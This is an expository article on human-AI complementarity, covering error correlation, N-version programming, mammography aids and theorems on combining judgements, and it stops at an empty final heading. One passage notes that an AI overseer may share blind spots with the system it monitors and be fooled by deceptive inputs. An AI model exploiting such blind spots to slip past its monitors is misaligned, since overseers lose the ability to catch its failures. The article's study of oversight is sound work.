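# Human-AI teams that combine different kinds of error

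## What it means for a human and an AI to complement each other

Human-AI complementarity is the idea that a person and an AI system working on the same cases can together get more of them right than either would alone. It applies wherever both can give their own answer, as when a radiologist and an image classifier read the same scan, or an auditor and a monitoring model check whether another AI system has misbehaved. This requires the two to make different mistakes. If the classifier misreads exactly the same scans as the radiologist, and in the same way, its second opinion adds nothing, however accurate it is.

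Researchers usually find a gain when they combine human and machine judgements statistically, but usually find none when a person sees the AI's answer and then decides. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, found that the average team beat the person working alone but fell short of the better of its two members. To understand why the two kinds of study reach different results, it helps to define what counts as a gain and what it is measured against.

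### Error profiles and the broken leg

An agent's error profile is which cases it gets wrong and how, not how many. Two agents with 85% accuracy can make exactly the same errors or err on entirely different cases. *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) traces the differences between people and machines to information and capability. A radiologist can talk to the patient and read the medical record, while a classifier may have only the image, and a driver-assistance system has lidar readings that the driver cannot see. Capability is what each does with the same information. People learn a task from a few trials and reason about causes, whereas a trained model picks up small variations across more data than anyone could read.

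The point about information is older than modern AI. In his 1954 book on clinical and statistical prediction, the American psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula that predicts whether a certain professor will go to the cinema. Even if the formula is very good, someone who knows that the professor has just broken his leg should overrule it. "Broken leg" has since become shorthand for a decisive fact that a person knows but a formula doesn't include.

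About twenty studies available to Meehl compared clinicians' informal judgement with a statistical rule, and the rule did as well or better in every one. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of his contribution, says his early conclusion strongly favoured the statistical side. His broken-leg example is consistent with this, because he did not conclude from it that people should overrule formulas often. The person is right and the formula wrong when there is a real broken leg, but someone who sees such exceptions everywhere will mostly overrule the formula when it is right.

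### Better than the human, and better than both

Suppose a person and an AI system each answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions without seeing the other's answers. The numbers are invented.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human right | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Human wrong | 130 | 70 | 200 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The AI scores 85% and the human 80%. They disagree on 210 questions, and a team can improve on the AI only through the 80 of those that the human alone answered correctly. Suppose the team keeps the 720 correct answers they share, gets 50 of those 80 right, and gets 110 of the 130 that only the AI answered correctly. It then scores 880 out of 1,000, or 88%. A team that is more accurate than either the human or the AI alone shows complementarity, which Vaccaro and her co-authors call synergy.

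Augmentation is a weaker standard, which requires the team to be more accurate than the human alone, whether or not it beats the AI. A team that keeps only 20 of the 80 answers that the human alone gets right, and loses 50 of the 130 that the AI alone gets right, scores 82%. That is two points better than the human but three points worse than the AI. Augmentation takes no skill here, since a person who tossed a coin on every disagreement would score 82.5% on average, and a person who always copied the AI would score 85%. To beat the AI, the team must settle more than 130 of the 210 disagreements (62%) correctly.

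Much of the early literature overlooked this distinction. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, presented at the human-computer interaction conference CHI in 2021, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) used the term "complementary performance" for a team that outperforms both members. They reviewed eight recent results that researchers had offered as evidence that AI explanations improve decisions, and concluded that none showed complementary performance. In most, the team did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. In one study, people asked to spot deceptive reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. In another, people estimating house prices were off by $331,000 on average, the team by $232,000 and the model by $200,000.

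The paper's own experiments used questions on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided participant, so that each could correct some of the other's mistakes. When judging whether beer reviews were positive, participants alone scored 82% and the AI 84%. Participants who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence scored 89%. So complementarity is possible when a person makes the decision with AI advice, at least on a task designed to allow it.

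Many experiments still cannot show whether a human and an AI complement each other, because the researchers did not test the AI alone. For *AutoAnalysis*, an automated update of their meta-analysis, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) collected 1,955 comparisons of a human-AI team with an unaided human, but only 171 also had a score for the AI.

### Opportunity, risk and the oracle ceiling

The table's two disagreement cells are called opportunity and risk. Opportunity is the share of cases in which the human is right and the AI is wrong, here 8%. Risk is the share in which the AI is right and the human is wrong, here 13%. The oracle ceiling is the score of an imaginary selector that picks a right answer whenever either member has one. Here it is 93%, the AI's 85% plus the 8% opportunity. Adding the 13% risk to the human's 80% gives the same figure. The ceiling therefore exceeds the better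 member's accuracy by the smaller of opportunity and risk. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) state this result in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* as min{Ω, R}, where Ω is opportunity and R is risk.

Their data provide real figures for the table. On 3,957 questions from tasks relevant to AI safety, committees of three human raters were right 62.5% of the time and Anthropic's model Sonnet 65.3%. Opportunity was 12.7% and risk 15.5%, so the oracle ceiling was 78.0%. Opportunity can never exceed the AI's own error rate, so it tends to shrink as the AI's lead over humans grows. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), the model GPT-5-mini led the human majority vote by 19 percentage points, and opportunity was 8.9%.

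The ceiling assumes an oracle that knows which member is right, but a real team has to guess from the signals it has, so a high ceiling doesn't predict how well the team will perform.

The ceiling applies only to teams that select between two existing answers. Team members who exchange information may reach a third. Hemmer and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who suspects a malignant tumour and an AI system that outputs "no cancer", when the tumour is in fact benign. Each has a piece of evidence that the other lacks. They also work through 25 imaginary cases in which the AI makes 13 errors and the human makes 15, including 5 cases that both get wrong. Choosing the better answer every time would still leave those 5 errors. Their imaginary team ends with 9. It corrects 6 of the AI's errors, 3 with the human's answer and 3 with an answer that neither member had, but gets 2 cases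 wrong that the AI had right. Teams have less room to find a new answer on yes-or-no questions, because two members who are both wrong must have given the same answer, and their agreement gives them no reason to look again.

### Four ways to combine two judgements

Pooling combines judgements that the human and the AI made without seeing each other's. The team can average numerical estimates. If the true price of a house is 100 and the human estimates 110 and the AI 94, the average is 102, which is closer than either estimate. A vote on a yes-or-no question is tied whenever the two members disagree, so the pooling rule also needs other information, usually each member's confidence or past accuracy.

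Routing, also called deferral, sends each case to whichever member is expected to be right. The simplest rule that Xu and colleagues tested uses the AI's answer when its confidence reaches a threshold and the human's answer otherwise. They chose the threshold on a separate set of cases. Another of their rules uses the answer of whichever member is more confident. This rule saves no human labour because a person must answer every case, whereas the threshold rule needs a person only when the AI's confidence is below the threshold.

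In an advice arrangement, the human sees the AI's output and makes the final decision. The output can be a bare recommendation, a recommendation with a confidence score, or several candidate answers with reasons. Unlike other arrangements, advice changes the human's judgement, so the table no longer describes how the person performs in the team. They may now accept the AI's wrong answer in some of the 80 cases they would have got right alone, an error known as automation bias. Shi and colleagues therefore track human accuracy separately on the cases that the AI gets wrong. In the table, this accuracy is 80 out of 150, or 53%. If a person copies every AI answer, their overall accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, but their accuracy on the AI's errors falls to zero.

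In independent second reading with arbitration, the human and the AI read each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; if they disagree, an arbiter, normally another person, decides. In the example, the arbiter would receive the 210 cases on which they disagree, but not the 70 on which they share an error. An arbiter who settled 80% of the 210 correctly would bring the total to 888 right answers.

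### Average accuracy and uncaught failures

A single accuracy figure treats all errors alike, which is unsuitable in most settings where people propose human-AI teams. Sensitivity is the share of real positives, such as scans that show a tumour, that a reader flags. Specificity is the share of real negatives that the reader leaves unflagged. If 10 scans in 1,000 show a tumour, a reader who calls every scan healthy is 99% accurate but has a sensitivity of zero.

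Calibration means that stated confidence matches how often answers are correct. For example, 80% of answers given with 80% confidence should be correct. Calibration matters for pooling and routing, but it is not enough. An AI system that attached 85% confidence to every one of the 1,000 answers above would be perfectly calibrated, but a router could not use those scores to tell which 150 were wrong.

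Robustness means fewer failures that nobody catches, including under conditions the team has not met before. It is a different goal from higher average accuracy, and the person who copies the AI becomes more accurate while making the team less robust. Before copying, the human's own answers contradicted the AI on 80 of its 150 errors, so 70 would have gone unchallenged. After copying, all 150 go unchallenged, although the human's average accuracy has risen by five points.

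Unfamiliar conditions make this worse, because the four cells describe one set of cases and may look quite different if the equipment, patients or adversary change. Xu and colleagues argue that, in the oversight of AI, an AI overseer may share blind spots with the system it monitors, and deceptive inputs may fool it. A person who makes different errors could therefore be worth keeping even where they add little to average performance. This is plausible, but a person may also do badly on unfamiliar cases, and an accuracy score from a fixed set of familiar questions cannot show who would do worse.

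### Is complementarity only a score after the fact?

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) argue in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that the field asks too much of the concept. Under the usual formal definition, a team achieves complementarity on a set of cases if its average loss, a measure of how far its answers fall from the truth, is smaller than both the human's and the AI's. Ferrario and colleagues object that this definition has little theory behind it and that applying it requires the true answers. A doctor facing a patient today does not have them, so she cannot use this comparison to tell whether to trust the AI, herself or neither. A past result also gives no assurance that the team will still do better after a software update or with a new mix of patients.

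Their other objections concern what the comparison leaves out. A human and an AI that both perform very poorly can achieve complementarity by performing slightly less poorly together, and a team can improve on average while doing worse for some subgroup of patients. The yes-or-no result also doesn't show how large the gain was or how much time and attention it took.

The proposed solution draws on reliabilism, the view in epistemology that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. By the same reasoning, a patient or regulator has reason to accept a team's answer if the whole process, including the human, the AI and the rules by which they interact, usually gives adequate answers for that task. A record of past complementarity is evidence of this reliability, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. It isn't necessary because a team that simply follows an AI that never errs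 on a task is reliable, even though no team can beat that AI. Other evidence has to come from tests under the intended conditions of use, staff training, and monitoring after updates. The proposal includes a checklist for reporting this evidence.

They also weigh the gain against the resources the interaction uses. Let Δ be the loss of the better member minus the loss of the team, c the resources used, and λ the smallest improvement per unit of resources that an institution will accept. The net gain is Δ − λc. In the 1,000-case example, the error rate falls from 15% to 12%, so Δ is 0.03. If a hospital requires an improvement of at least 0.02 for each extra minute per case, a team that takes one extra minute has a net gain of 0.01, and a team that takes two has a net gain of −0.01.

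The objection that measuring complementarity requires the true answers is correct, but it applies to every accuracy figure, as Ferrario and colleagues acknowledge, and people often rely on track records without knowing today's answer. The objections about cost and subgroups are harder to dismiss, because a study can report complementarity without addressing either. The repair Ferrario and colleagues propose leaves much to judgement. They let the weight of each kind of evidence vary with the setting, so two regulators could read the same file and disagree about whether the process is reliable. On cost, at least, they ask institutions to state and defend their λ, which gives others a specific number to contest.

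## Theory: how different errors reduce shared failure

The argument for keeping a person alongside a more accurate AI system to protect against uncaught failures has three premises. First, a failure causes harm when nobody catches it. Second, human and AI failures have partly different causes, so they occur in partly different cases. Third, disagreement between the two leads to a useful response, such as a second look or a halt.

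The premise about harm fits tasks in which the check comes before the action. In cancer screening, a classifier's miss doesn't harm the patient if the radiologist spots the tumour before the result goes out. The premise fits badly where an AI system acts before anyone can review it, for example by deleting a database, because one failure is then enough to cause harm. It also leaves out false alarms. A clinic may recall a healthy patient for a biopsy she doesn't need, and a second checker can make that more likely.

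### How often both are wrong

Whether human and AI failures fall on different cases is a matter of degree. Let e₁ be the human's error rate and e₂ the AI's. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on a share e₁e₂ of cases. To measure the departure from independence, give each agent an error indicator that equals 1 when the agent is wrong and 0 when it is right. The product of the two indicators is 1 only when both are wrong, so its average is P(both wrong), and the covariance of the indicators is P(both wrong) − e₁e₂. Shi and colleagues call this quantity excess joint error. Dividing it by the two standard deviations, which for an indicator with mean e is √(e(1−e)), gives the error correlation φ. Rearranging:

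P(both wrong) = e₁e₂ + φ√(e₁(1−e₁)e₂(1−e₂))

If each agent is wrong 10% of the time, both are wrong on 1% of cases at φ = 0, 4.6% at φ = 0.4 and 6.4% at φ = 0.6. Shi and colleagues measured φ values close to the last two, 0.41 for human-model pairs and 0.60 for a pair of AI models. The second agent is right on 90% of the first agent's errors if the errors are independent, but on only 54% at φ = 0.4 and 36% at φ = 0.6. In the earlier 1,000-case table, both were wrong on 7% of cases, compared with 3% if their errors were independent, so φ is about 0.28.

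A less accurate partner can therefore leave fewer shared failures than a more accurate one. If an AI system is wrong 10% of the time, pairing it with a second AI that has the same error rate and φ = 0.6 leaves both wrong in 6.4% of cases. Pairing it with a person who is wrong 20% of the time, but whose errors correlate with the AI's at only φ = 0.2, leaves both wrong in 4.4% of cases. This advantage disappears if the person's correlation with the AI rises to φ = 0.4, which leaves both wrong in 6.8% of cases.

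Negative correlation would reduce shared failure further, but the correlation can be only slightly negative when both agents are accurate. For two agents with 10% error rates, the lowest possible φ is −0.11, at which they never fail together.

### Averaging two estimates

For numerical estimates, such as house prices, the equivalent question is how large the error of the average is. Let s₁ and s₂ be the standard deviations of the two agents' errors and ρ the correlation between those errors. If neither agent is biased, the error of a simple average has variance

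(s₁² + s₂² + 2ρs₁s₂) / 4

When the human and the AI are equally accurate, the error variance of their average is s²(1 + ρ)/2, where s is the standard deviation of each one's errors and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Compared with either one alone, averaging cuts the typical error by 29% if their errors are uncorrelated and by 11% if the correlation is 0.6. Averaging doesn't remove a bias they share. If both overprice every house by 5%, so does their average.

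A simple average with a weaker partner beats the better agent alone only if s₂/s₁ is less than √(3 + ρ²) − ρ. At ρ = 0 the weaker partner's errors can be up to 1.73 times as large, but at ρ = 0.5 the limit is 1.30 times. Giving the better agent more weight helps. If the better agent's typical error is 10, the weaker one's is 20, and their errors are uncorrelated, a simple average has a typical error of 11.2, which is worse than the better agent alone. Giving the weaker agent a weight of 20% reduces it to 8.9. The best weight for the weaker agent shrinks as the correlation rises and reaches zero when ρ equals s₁/s₂, which is 0.5 in this example.

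Choosing such weights requires knowing roughly how accurate the AI is on the task, and people often don't know this when the model or the task is new. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) ask what a person can safely do without that knowledge. In their basic model, the person's and the AI's estimates both have normally distributed errors. The person knows how the two estimates and the truth vary together, except for how closely the AI's estimate tracks the truth. The person wants a rule that makes some use of the AI and is never worse, on average, than relying on their own estimate, at every possible level of AI quality.

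Such a rule exists if the person can assume some minimum positive covariance between the AI's estimate and the truth, and if the two agents' errors have zero or negative correlation. The rule takes the part of the AI's estimate that the person's own estimate doesn't predict, and moves the person's estimate a small distance in that direction. Positively correlated errors make the guarantee much harder to obtain. For example, if noise makes up 40% of the variance in the person's estimates, the covariance between the errors must be less than 40% of the assumed minimum. The AI has to be better, or the person worse, as the errors overlap more. If the person knew the AI's quality exactly, any new information in its estimate would be enough for such a rule to exist.

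Byun and Wilder guarantee augmentation, not complementarity, because they compare the result with the human alone. The forecasting and social-science data they examined had positively correlated errors, which is the harder case.

### Why separately built systems fail together

Two agents who never communicate do not necessarily fail independently. In the 1980s, software engineers tested whether separately written programs do. In N-version programming, several people or teams write a program from the same specification, the versions run in parallel, and the system uses the majority's output. With three versions, the system gives a wrong output only if at least two fail on the same input, which would be very rare if failures were independent.

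Knight and Leveson tested 27 programs in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine of them, and students at the University of California, Irvine wrote eighteen. Each student worked separately from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. A program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and then ran on a million more. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 127 expected if they had failed independently at the same individual rates.

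Some pairs were far worse. One Virginia program failed on 323 tests, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. The Irvine program failed on only 936 tests in total, so if the two had failed independently, they would have shared less than one failure on average. The least reliable program in the experiment, with 9,656 failures, would have been a much better check on the Virginia program, because it was right on 287 of those 323 tests.

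Some of the overlap came from students making the same mistake. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first failed whenever the second did. But a shared misconception didn't always produce shared failures. Four students compared the cosines of angles when they should have compared the angles, which goes wrong in borderline cases because computers round numbers. This caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, yet more than one of them failed on the same test only eight times.

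Knight and Leveson studied small programs that students wrote, all for one problem. They conclude that anyone who calculates the reliability of multiple versions by assuming they fail independently will overestimate it, though not that multiple versions are useless.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown mathematically why programmers who work apart can produce programs that fail together. Let d(x) be the difficulty of input x, meaning the share of all potential programmers whose program would fail on it. If you pick two programmers at random, both of their programs fail on x with probability d(x)². Averaged over inputs, this is

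E[d²] = (E[d])² + Var(d)

where (E[d])² is what independence predicts. The excess is the variance of difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. Low failure rates don't remove it.

With mostly easy inputs and a few very hard ones, the variance can swamp the independent part. Suppose two agents each get 2% of easy cases and 82% of hard cases wrong, and a tenth of the cases are hard for each, so that each is wrong 10% of the time. How often both are wrong depends on whether the same cases are hard for both:

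| Overlap between the two agents' hard cases | Both wrong |
|---|---|
| The same cases are hard for both | 6.8% |
| Half of each agent's hard cases are also hard for the other | 3.6% |
| No case is hard for both | 0.4% |
| Independent errors, for comparison | 1.0% |

Adding more agents of the same kind is an inefficient way to reduce errors. For a hypothetical population of programs that fail on average twice in 10,000 inputs, Eckhardt and Lee calculated that a majority vote would need seventeen programs to bring the failure probability below one in a billion, whereas five would be enough if the programs failed independently. On any input that most of the population gets wrong, adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely.

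To get below the independent rate, a team needs agents that find different cases difficult. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions from deliberately different development methods and showed that using different methods reduces the probability of simultaneous failure. When the two agents have separate difficulty functions, the excess over the independent rate is the covariance between those functions, which can be negative, as in the table's third row.

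The best theoretical reason to expect a benefit from combining a person and an AI system is that they are more like two development methods than like two students from similar courses. However, they are unlikely to reach the third row, because a blurred scan is hard for anyone, and a classifier that learned from radiologists' labels may have learned their mistakes too. Language models have also made extra versions of a program inexpensive, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with producing many of them. By the same reasoning, there is at least as much reason to expect shared difficulties among versions from a single model as among the students' programs.

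Testing also can't show whether two agents fail independently when failures are very rare. If each agent fails once in 1,000 cases and their failures are independent, both will fail together about once in a million cases, and it would take many millions of cases to tell whether the true rate is that low. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify the independence assumption at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs. The same problem applies to a human-AI team whose purpose is to stop rare disasters. We can measure how correlated the team's errors are on ordinary cases, but we may not be able to measure this for the disasters it is meant to stop.

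### Acting on a disagreement

Different errors prevent harm only if the disagreements they cause lead to a response. Knight and Leveson describe two systems that did this well. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the wing's slats and flaps. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected after a short delay and the crew could land using backup procedures. Around Gothenburg, Swedish State Railways ran two programs to control its signals and switched them to red if the results differed. Neither system had to determine which program was right, because each had a safe state to fall back on.

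Many tasks have no such state. Eckhardt and Lee assume that no higher authority could cope with the loss of a critical function, so they count even a detected failure as a failure. In medicine, the patient has to get an answer, so the team needs a rule for choosing one.

The choice of rule can matter more than the error correlation. Suppose a human and an AI each have a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90, and that their errors are independent both among scans with a tumour and among healthy scans. The last two columns give the resulting counts for 1,000 scans, 10 of which show a tumour.

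| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Tumours flagged, of 10 | False alarms, of 990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 0.85 | 0.90 | 8.5 | 99 |
| Flag if either flags | 0.978 | 0.81 | 9.8 | 188 |
| Flag only if both flag | 0.723 | 0.99 | 7.2 | 10 |

The "both flag" rule raises overall accuracy from 90% to 98.7% but misses more tumours than a single agent would. The "either flags" rule lowers accuracy to 81% but misses almost none, so it is the better rule for reducing missed tumours, as long as the clinic can handle nearly twice as many false alarms. An arbiter who settled every disagreement correctly would match the better rule on each measure, with a sensitivity of 0.978 and a specificity of 0.99, but would have to review about 181 of the 1,000 scans.

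Correlated errors shrink both the gain in sensitivity and the loss of specificity. With φ = 0.4 within each group of scans, the "either flags" rule has a sensitivity of 0.927 and a specificity of 0.846. A single reader could also catch more tumours by flagging more doubtful scans, so a fair test of the second agent is whether adding it catches more tumours than that reader would alone with the same number of false alarms.

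Correlated errors also make agreement between the human and the AI weaker evidence that their answer is correct. In the 1,000-case table, they agree on 790 cases and are wrong on 70 of those, or 8.9%. If their errors were independent and their individual error rates stayed the same, only 4.2% of their shared answers would be wrong. Knight and Leveson note that some engineers had proposed testing safety-critical software by running two versions on many inputs and treating the output as correct whenever the versions agreed. Such a test can't find a fault that makes both versions give the same wrong answer.

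### A reader with a computer aid

The calculations so far take each agent's error rate as fixed, but advice can change the human's error rate. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) models this effect in breast screening. A radiologist, or reader, examines mammograms with a tool that marks features worth a closer look, but the reader still decides whether to recall the patient. The models cover only patients who have cancer, so a failure is a missed cancer.

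In the first model the reader examines the films alone, then looks at the tool's marks and gives every marked feature the same attention as one they found themselves. A cancer escapes notice only if both the tool and the reader overlook it. Once someone or something has picked it out, the reader must still classify it correctly. With m as the probability that the tool fails to mark the cancer, h that the reader overlooks it, and c that the reader misclassifies it, independent failures would give

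P(missed cancer) = mh + (1 − mh)c

If all three probabilities were 10%, the tool would cut missed cancers from 19% to 10.9%. Almost all the remaining misses would be misclassifications, for which the reader has no backup.

Strigini and colleagues doubt that this model describes real readers. Cancers that are hard for a reader to notice may also be hard for the tool to mark, which adds a covariance term to mh. Readers may not notice and classify in separate steps, or may look at the marks first, and a mark may change how they classify a feature. Their second model therefore makes no assumption about how the tool affects the reader. It needs only the probability that the reader misses a cancer when the tool has marked it and when it has not:

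P(missed) = P(missed | marked)·P(marked) + P(missed | unmarked)·P(unmarked)

Because both the tool and the reader do worse on some cancers than others, they apply this to each class of case separately. Their example uses invented but realistic figures:

| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers in normal screening | 90% | 10% |
| Tool fails to mark the cancer | 7% | 41% |
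| Reader misses it when marked | 14% | 40% |
| Reader misses it when unmarked | 18% | 90% |
| Missed overall | 14.3% | 60.5% |

In normal screening, the reader and tool together miss 18.9% of cancers. In a trial where 20% of the cancers were difficult, they would miss 23.5%, even if neither behaved differently. A trial's main result may therefore not apply in the clinic.

In the same example, improving the tool on difficult cancers would help more than improving it on easy ones. If engineers made the tool ten times less likely to miss easy cancers, the overall miss rate in screening would fall only from 18.9% to 18.7%. The same improvement on difficult cancers, which are one-ninth as common, would lower it to 17.1%. The reader's miss rate rises by 4 percentage points when the tool fails to mark an easy cancer, but by 50 points when it fails to mark a difficult one. Even with a perfect tool,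 the overall miss rate would be 16.6%, because readers miss some cancers that the tool has marked.

Across all cancers in screening, the tool fails to mark 10.4%, and a missing mark raises the reader's miss rate by 8.6 percentage points on average. The tool's failures add 2.3 percentage points to the overall miss rate, rather than the 0.9 points found by multiplying these two figures, because the tool fails most often on the cancers where the reader's success is most closely tied to the mark. This is a form of error correlation that allows for the reader having seen the marks.

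The 50-point gap doesn't prove that the marks influence the reader. A class labelled "difficult" might contain some cancers that both the reader and the tool find and others that both miss, which would produce a gap even if the reader ignored every mark. The 90% figure also doesn't show how well the reader would do without the tool. Someone who takes an unmarked film to be clear may miss cancers they would have found alone, in which case the tool has created a shared failure. To find such effects, Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed data from 50 readers who had judged 180 mammograms both with and without computer support.

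The conditional rates may also change once the tool is in use. Strigini and colleagues expect readers to adapt as they learn how it behaves, some becoming more complacent about its prompts and others better at spotting its failures. They add that readers may be slow to notice a change in how often the tool misses cancers, because cancers are rare in screening and the tool seldom misses one.

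## Theory: when a team can beat both of its members

Two agents that make different errors can still form a team less accurate than its better member, because the team has to settle each disagreement without knowing who is right. Several recent theorems concern what a team needs to know, or what its members need to be like, to settle enough disagreements correctly.

### Why calibrated confidence is not enough

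A team can settle a disagreement by comparing how confident its two members are. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, studied what this can guarantee. In their model, the human and the AI each give a probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. Both are perfectly calibrated, so when either gives a probability of 0.9, the answer is yes 90% of the time. A fixed rule then turns the two probabilities into one answer, for example by answering yes if their average is above 0.5, or by following the more confident member.

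Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if, on every possible set of cases, it is at least as accurate as the less accurate member. This is a much lower standard than complementarity. They prove that a rule can meet it only by always following the same member, except when another member is completely certain.

The proof constructs a set of cases on which a given rule fails. Take averaging, and suppose that the human gives 0.9 and the AI gives 0.4. The average is 0.65, so the rule answers yes. Applied to these numbers, the construction produces 32 cases:

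| Cases | True answer | Human | AI | Average | Rule's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | Yes | 0.9 | 1 | 0.95 | Yes (right) |
| 3 | No | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 | Yes (wrong) |
| 2 | Yes | 1 | 0.4 | 0.70 | Yes (right) |

Both members are calibrated. The human gives 0.9 in 30 cases, of which 27 are yes, and the AI gives 0.4 in five cases, of which two are yes. Alone, the human is right on 29 cases and the AI on 30, while averaging is right on 29. With 32 more cases in which the human and the AI swap roles, each member is right on 59 of the 64 cases, but averaging and following the more confident member are each right on only 58.

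A similar construction works against any other fixed rule that sometimes contradicts each member. For each member, it takes a pair of probabilities at which the rule contradicts that member, makes the rule's answer wrong for that pair, and adds other cases until both members are calibrated. Because the rule uses only the two probabilities, it gives the same wrong answer every time that pair occurs. Combining the sets of cases built for each member gives a set on which the rule does worse than both members.

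The rule fails because a member's calibration holds only on average over all the cases where that member gives a particular probability. The answer is yes in 90% of the 30 cases where the human gives 0.9, but in none of the three of those cases where the AI gives 0.4.

This is a worst-case result. Every such rule fails on some set of cases, but that set may be as contrived as the one above, so the theorem is compatible with the finding that pooling usually helps. The result also depends on how researchers score the team. Peng and colleagues point out that if the score is the squared error of the team's probability, averaging can never do worse than the worse member. On the same 64 cases, the team gets fewer answers right than either member, but its averaged probabilities have a mean squared error of 0.047, compared with 0.061 for each member.

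The exception for certainty is useful in practice because a calibrated agent that gives a probability of exactly 1 is always right. One member can therefore decide every case except those where the other is certain. Peng and colleagues compare this to sports in which officials leave some decisions, such as line calls in tennis, to an automated system when it is certain. Meehl's broken-leg example is similar, since someone who has seen the plaster cast can safely ignore the formula.

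A confidence of 0.95 gives no such guarantee, because the 5% of errors might all fall in the cases where that member overrules the other. But the possible damage shrinks as confidence rises. If a calibrated radiologist overrules a classifier only when she is 99.9% sure, at most one in 1,000 of her judgements at that confidence can be a wrong override.

### Independence or a joint record

Peng and colleagues identify two conditions that explain why other methods of combining judgements succeed, one of which is independence. Under Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem, if jurors vote independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority is more accurate than any one juror.

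If yes and no are equally common and the two judgements are independent once the true answer is fixed, a team can also work out what to do when the human gives 0.9 and the AI 0.4. The human's odds in favour of yes are 9 to 1, and the AI's are 2 to 3. Multiplying them gives 6 to 1, or a probability of 86%. In the constructed example, the answer was always no when the human and the AI gave these same probabilities. A team that has only the two probabilities can't tell which situation it is in. The programming experiments of the 1980s also showed that working separately doesn't make errors independent.

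The other condition is a joint record of past cases, with both members' probabilities and the true answer for each. A team with such a record of the 64 cases would learn that the answer is no when one member gives 0.9 and the other gives 0.4, and could get all 64 right. Systems that learn when to defer to a person train on this kind of data.

The need for a joint record may partly explain why statistical combinations do better than people who receive advice. Researchers often have the true answers for some cases and can use them to set the combination rule, as Xu and colleagues did when choosing their confidence threshold. A person who disagrees with an AI system that reports 85% confidence rarely knows how often the system is right in such cases. Peng and colleagues argue that typical advice arrangements guarantee neither independence nor joint knowledge, so even an unbiased person would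 struggle to combine the two judgements well.

The theorem can't show how much of the difference this explains. It also leaves out people's ability to re-examine a case, which fixed rules lack. A radiologist who disagrees with a classifier can look at the scan again and may find something that neither probability reflected.

### Each member needs cases it handles better

A joint record can help a team choose between its members only if each is better than the other on some of the cases. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, make this precise by dividing cases into groups called regimes. All cases in a regime have the same expected human error and the same expected AI error. A regime can be as narrow as women in their late twenties who have diabetes and whose scans came from one particular MRI machine, an example from Donahue's (2022) plain-language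 summary of the same title. The regimes have to exist, but nobody has to know what they are.

The model assumes that the team's loss in each regime lies between the human's and the AI's, as it would if a doctor gave some weight to their own judgement and some to the AI's. If the AI is at least as good as the human in every regime, the team can't beat it, because giving weight to the human's judgement can't reduce the loss. The same is true with the roles reversed. So a team can beat both of its members only if the human is better in at least one regime and the AI is better in at least one other.

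That is necessary but not enough, because the doctor must also give enough weight to the better member in each regime. Donahue and colleagues illustrate this with two equally common groups of patients. The human's average loss is always 0.75 and the AI's 0.50, and the doctor always gives 75% of the weight to whichever is better for that group:

| | Group A | Group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Smaller differences** | | | |
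| Human | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| AI | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Team | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| **Larger differences** | | | |
| Human | 1.15 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| AI | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Team | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

The doctor is equally good at judging whom to trust in both halves of the table, but the team beats the AI only when the differences between the members are larger. With larger differences, the team can give more weight to the worse member and still beat the AI. The worse member's weight in each group must be less than about 32%, compared with about 19% when the differences are smaller. If the doctor gives 90% of the weight to the worse member in the "smaller differences" example, the team's loss is 0.79, which is worse than either member alone.

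Complementarity of this kind makes decisions worse for some patients. The doctor is necessarily better than the AI for at least one group, and any weight she gives to the AI there makes her decisions worse than they were without it. In the "larger differences" example, the loss for group B rises from 0.35 to 0.46 when the doctor starts using the AI. Donahue and colleagues conclude that complementarity conflicts with the requirement that every group benefit. But it doesn't have to widen the gap between groups. In this example, the gap falls from 0.80 under the doctor alone to almost zero under the team.

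The assumption that the team's loss lies between its members' losses is less realistic when the members can exchange information. It rules out cases like Hemmer and colleagues' example, in which a radiologist and an AI system together reach a correct diagnosis that neither had made alone.

### What has to happen when someone overrules the AI

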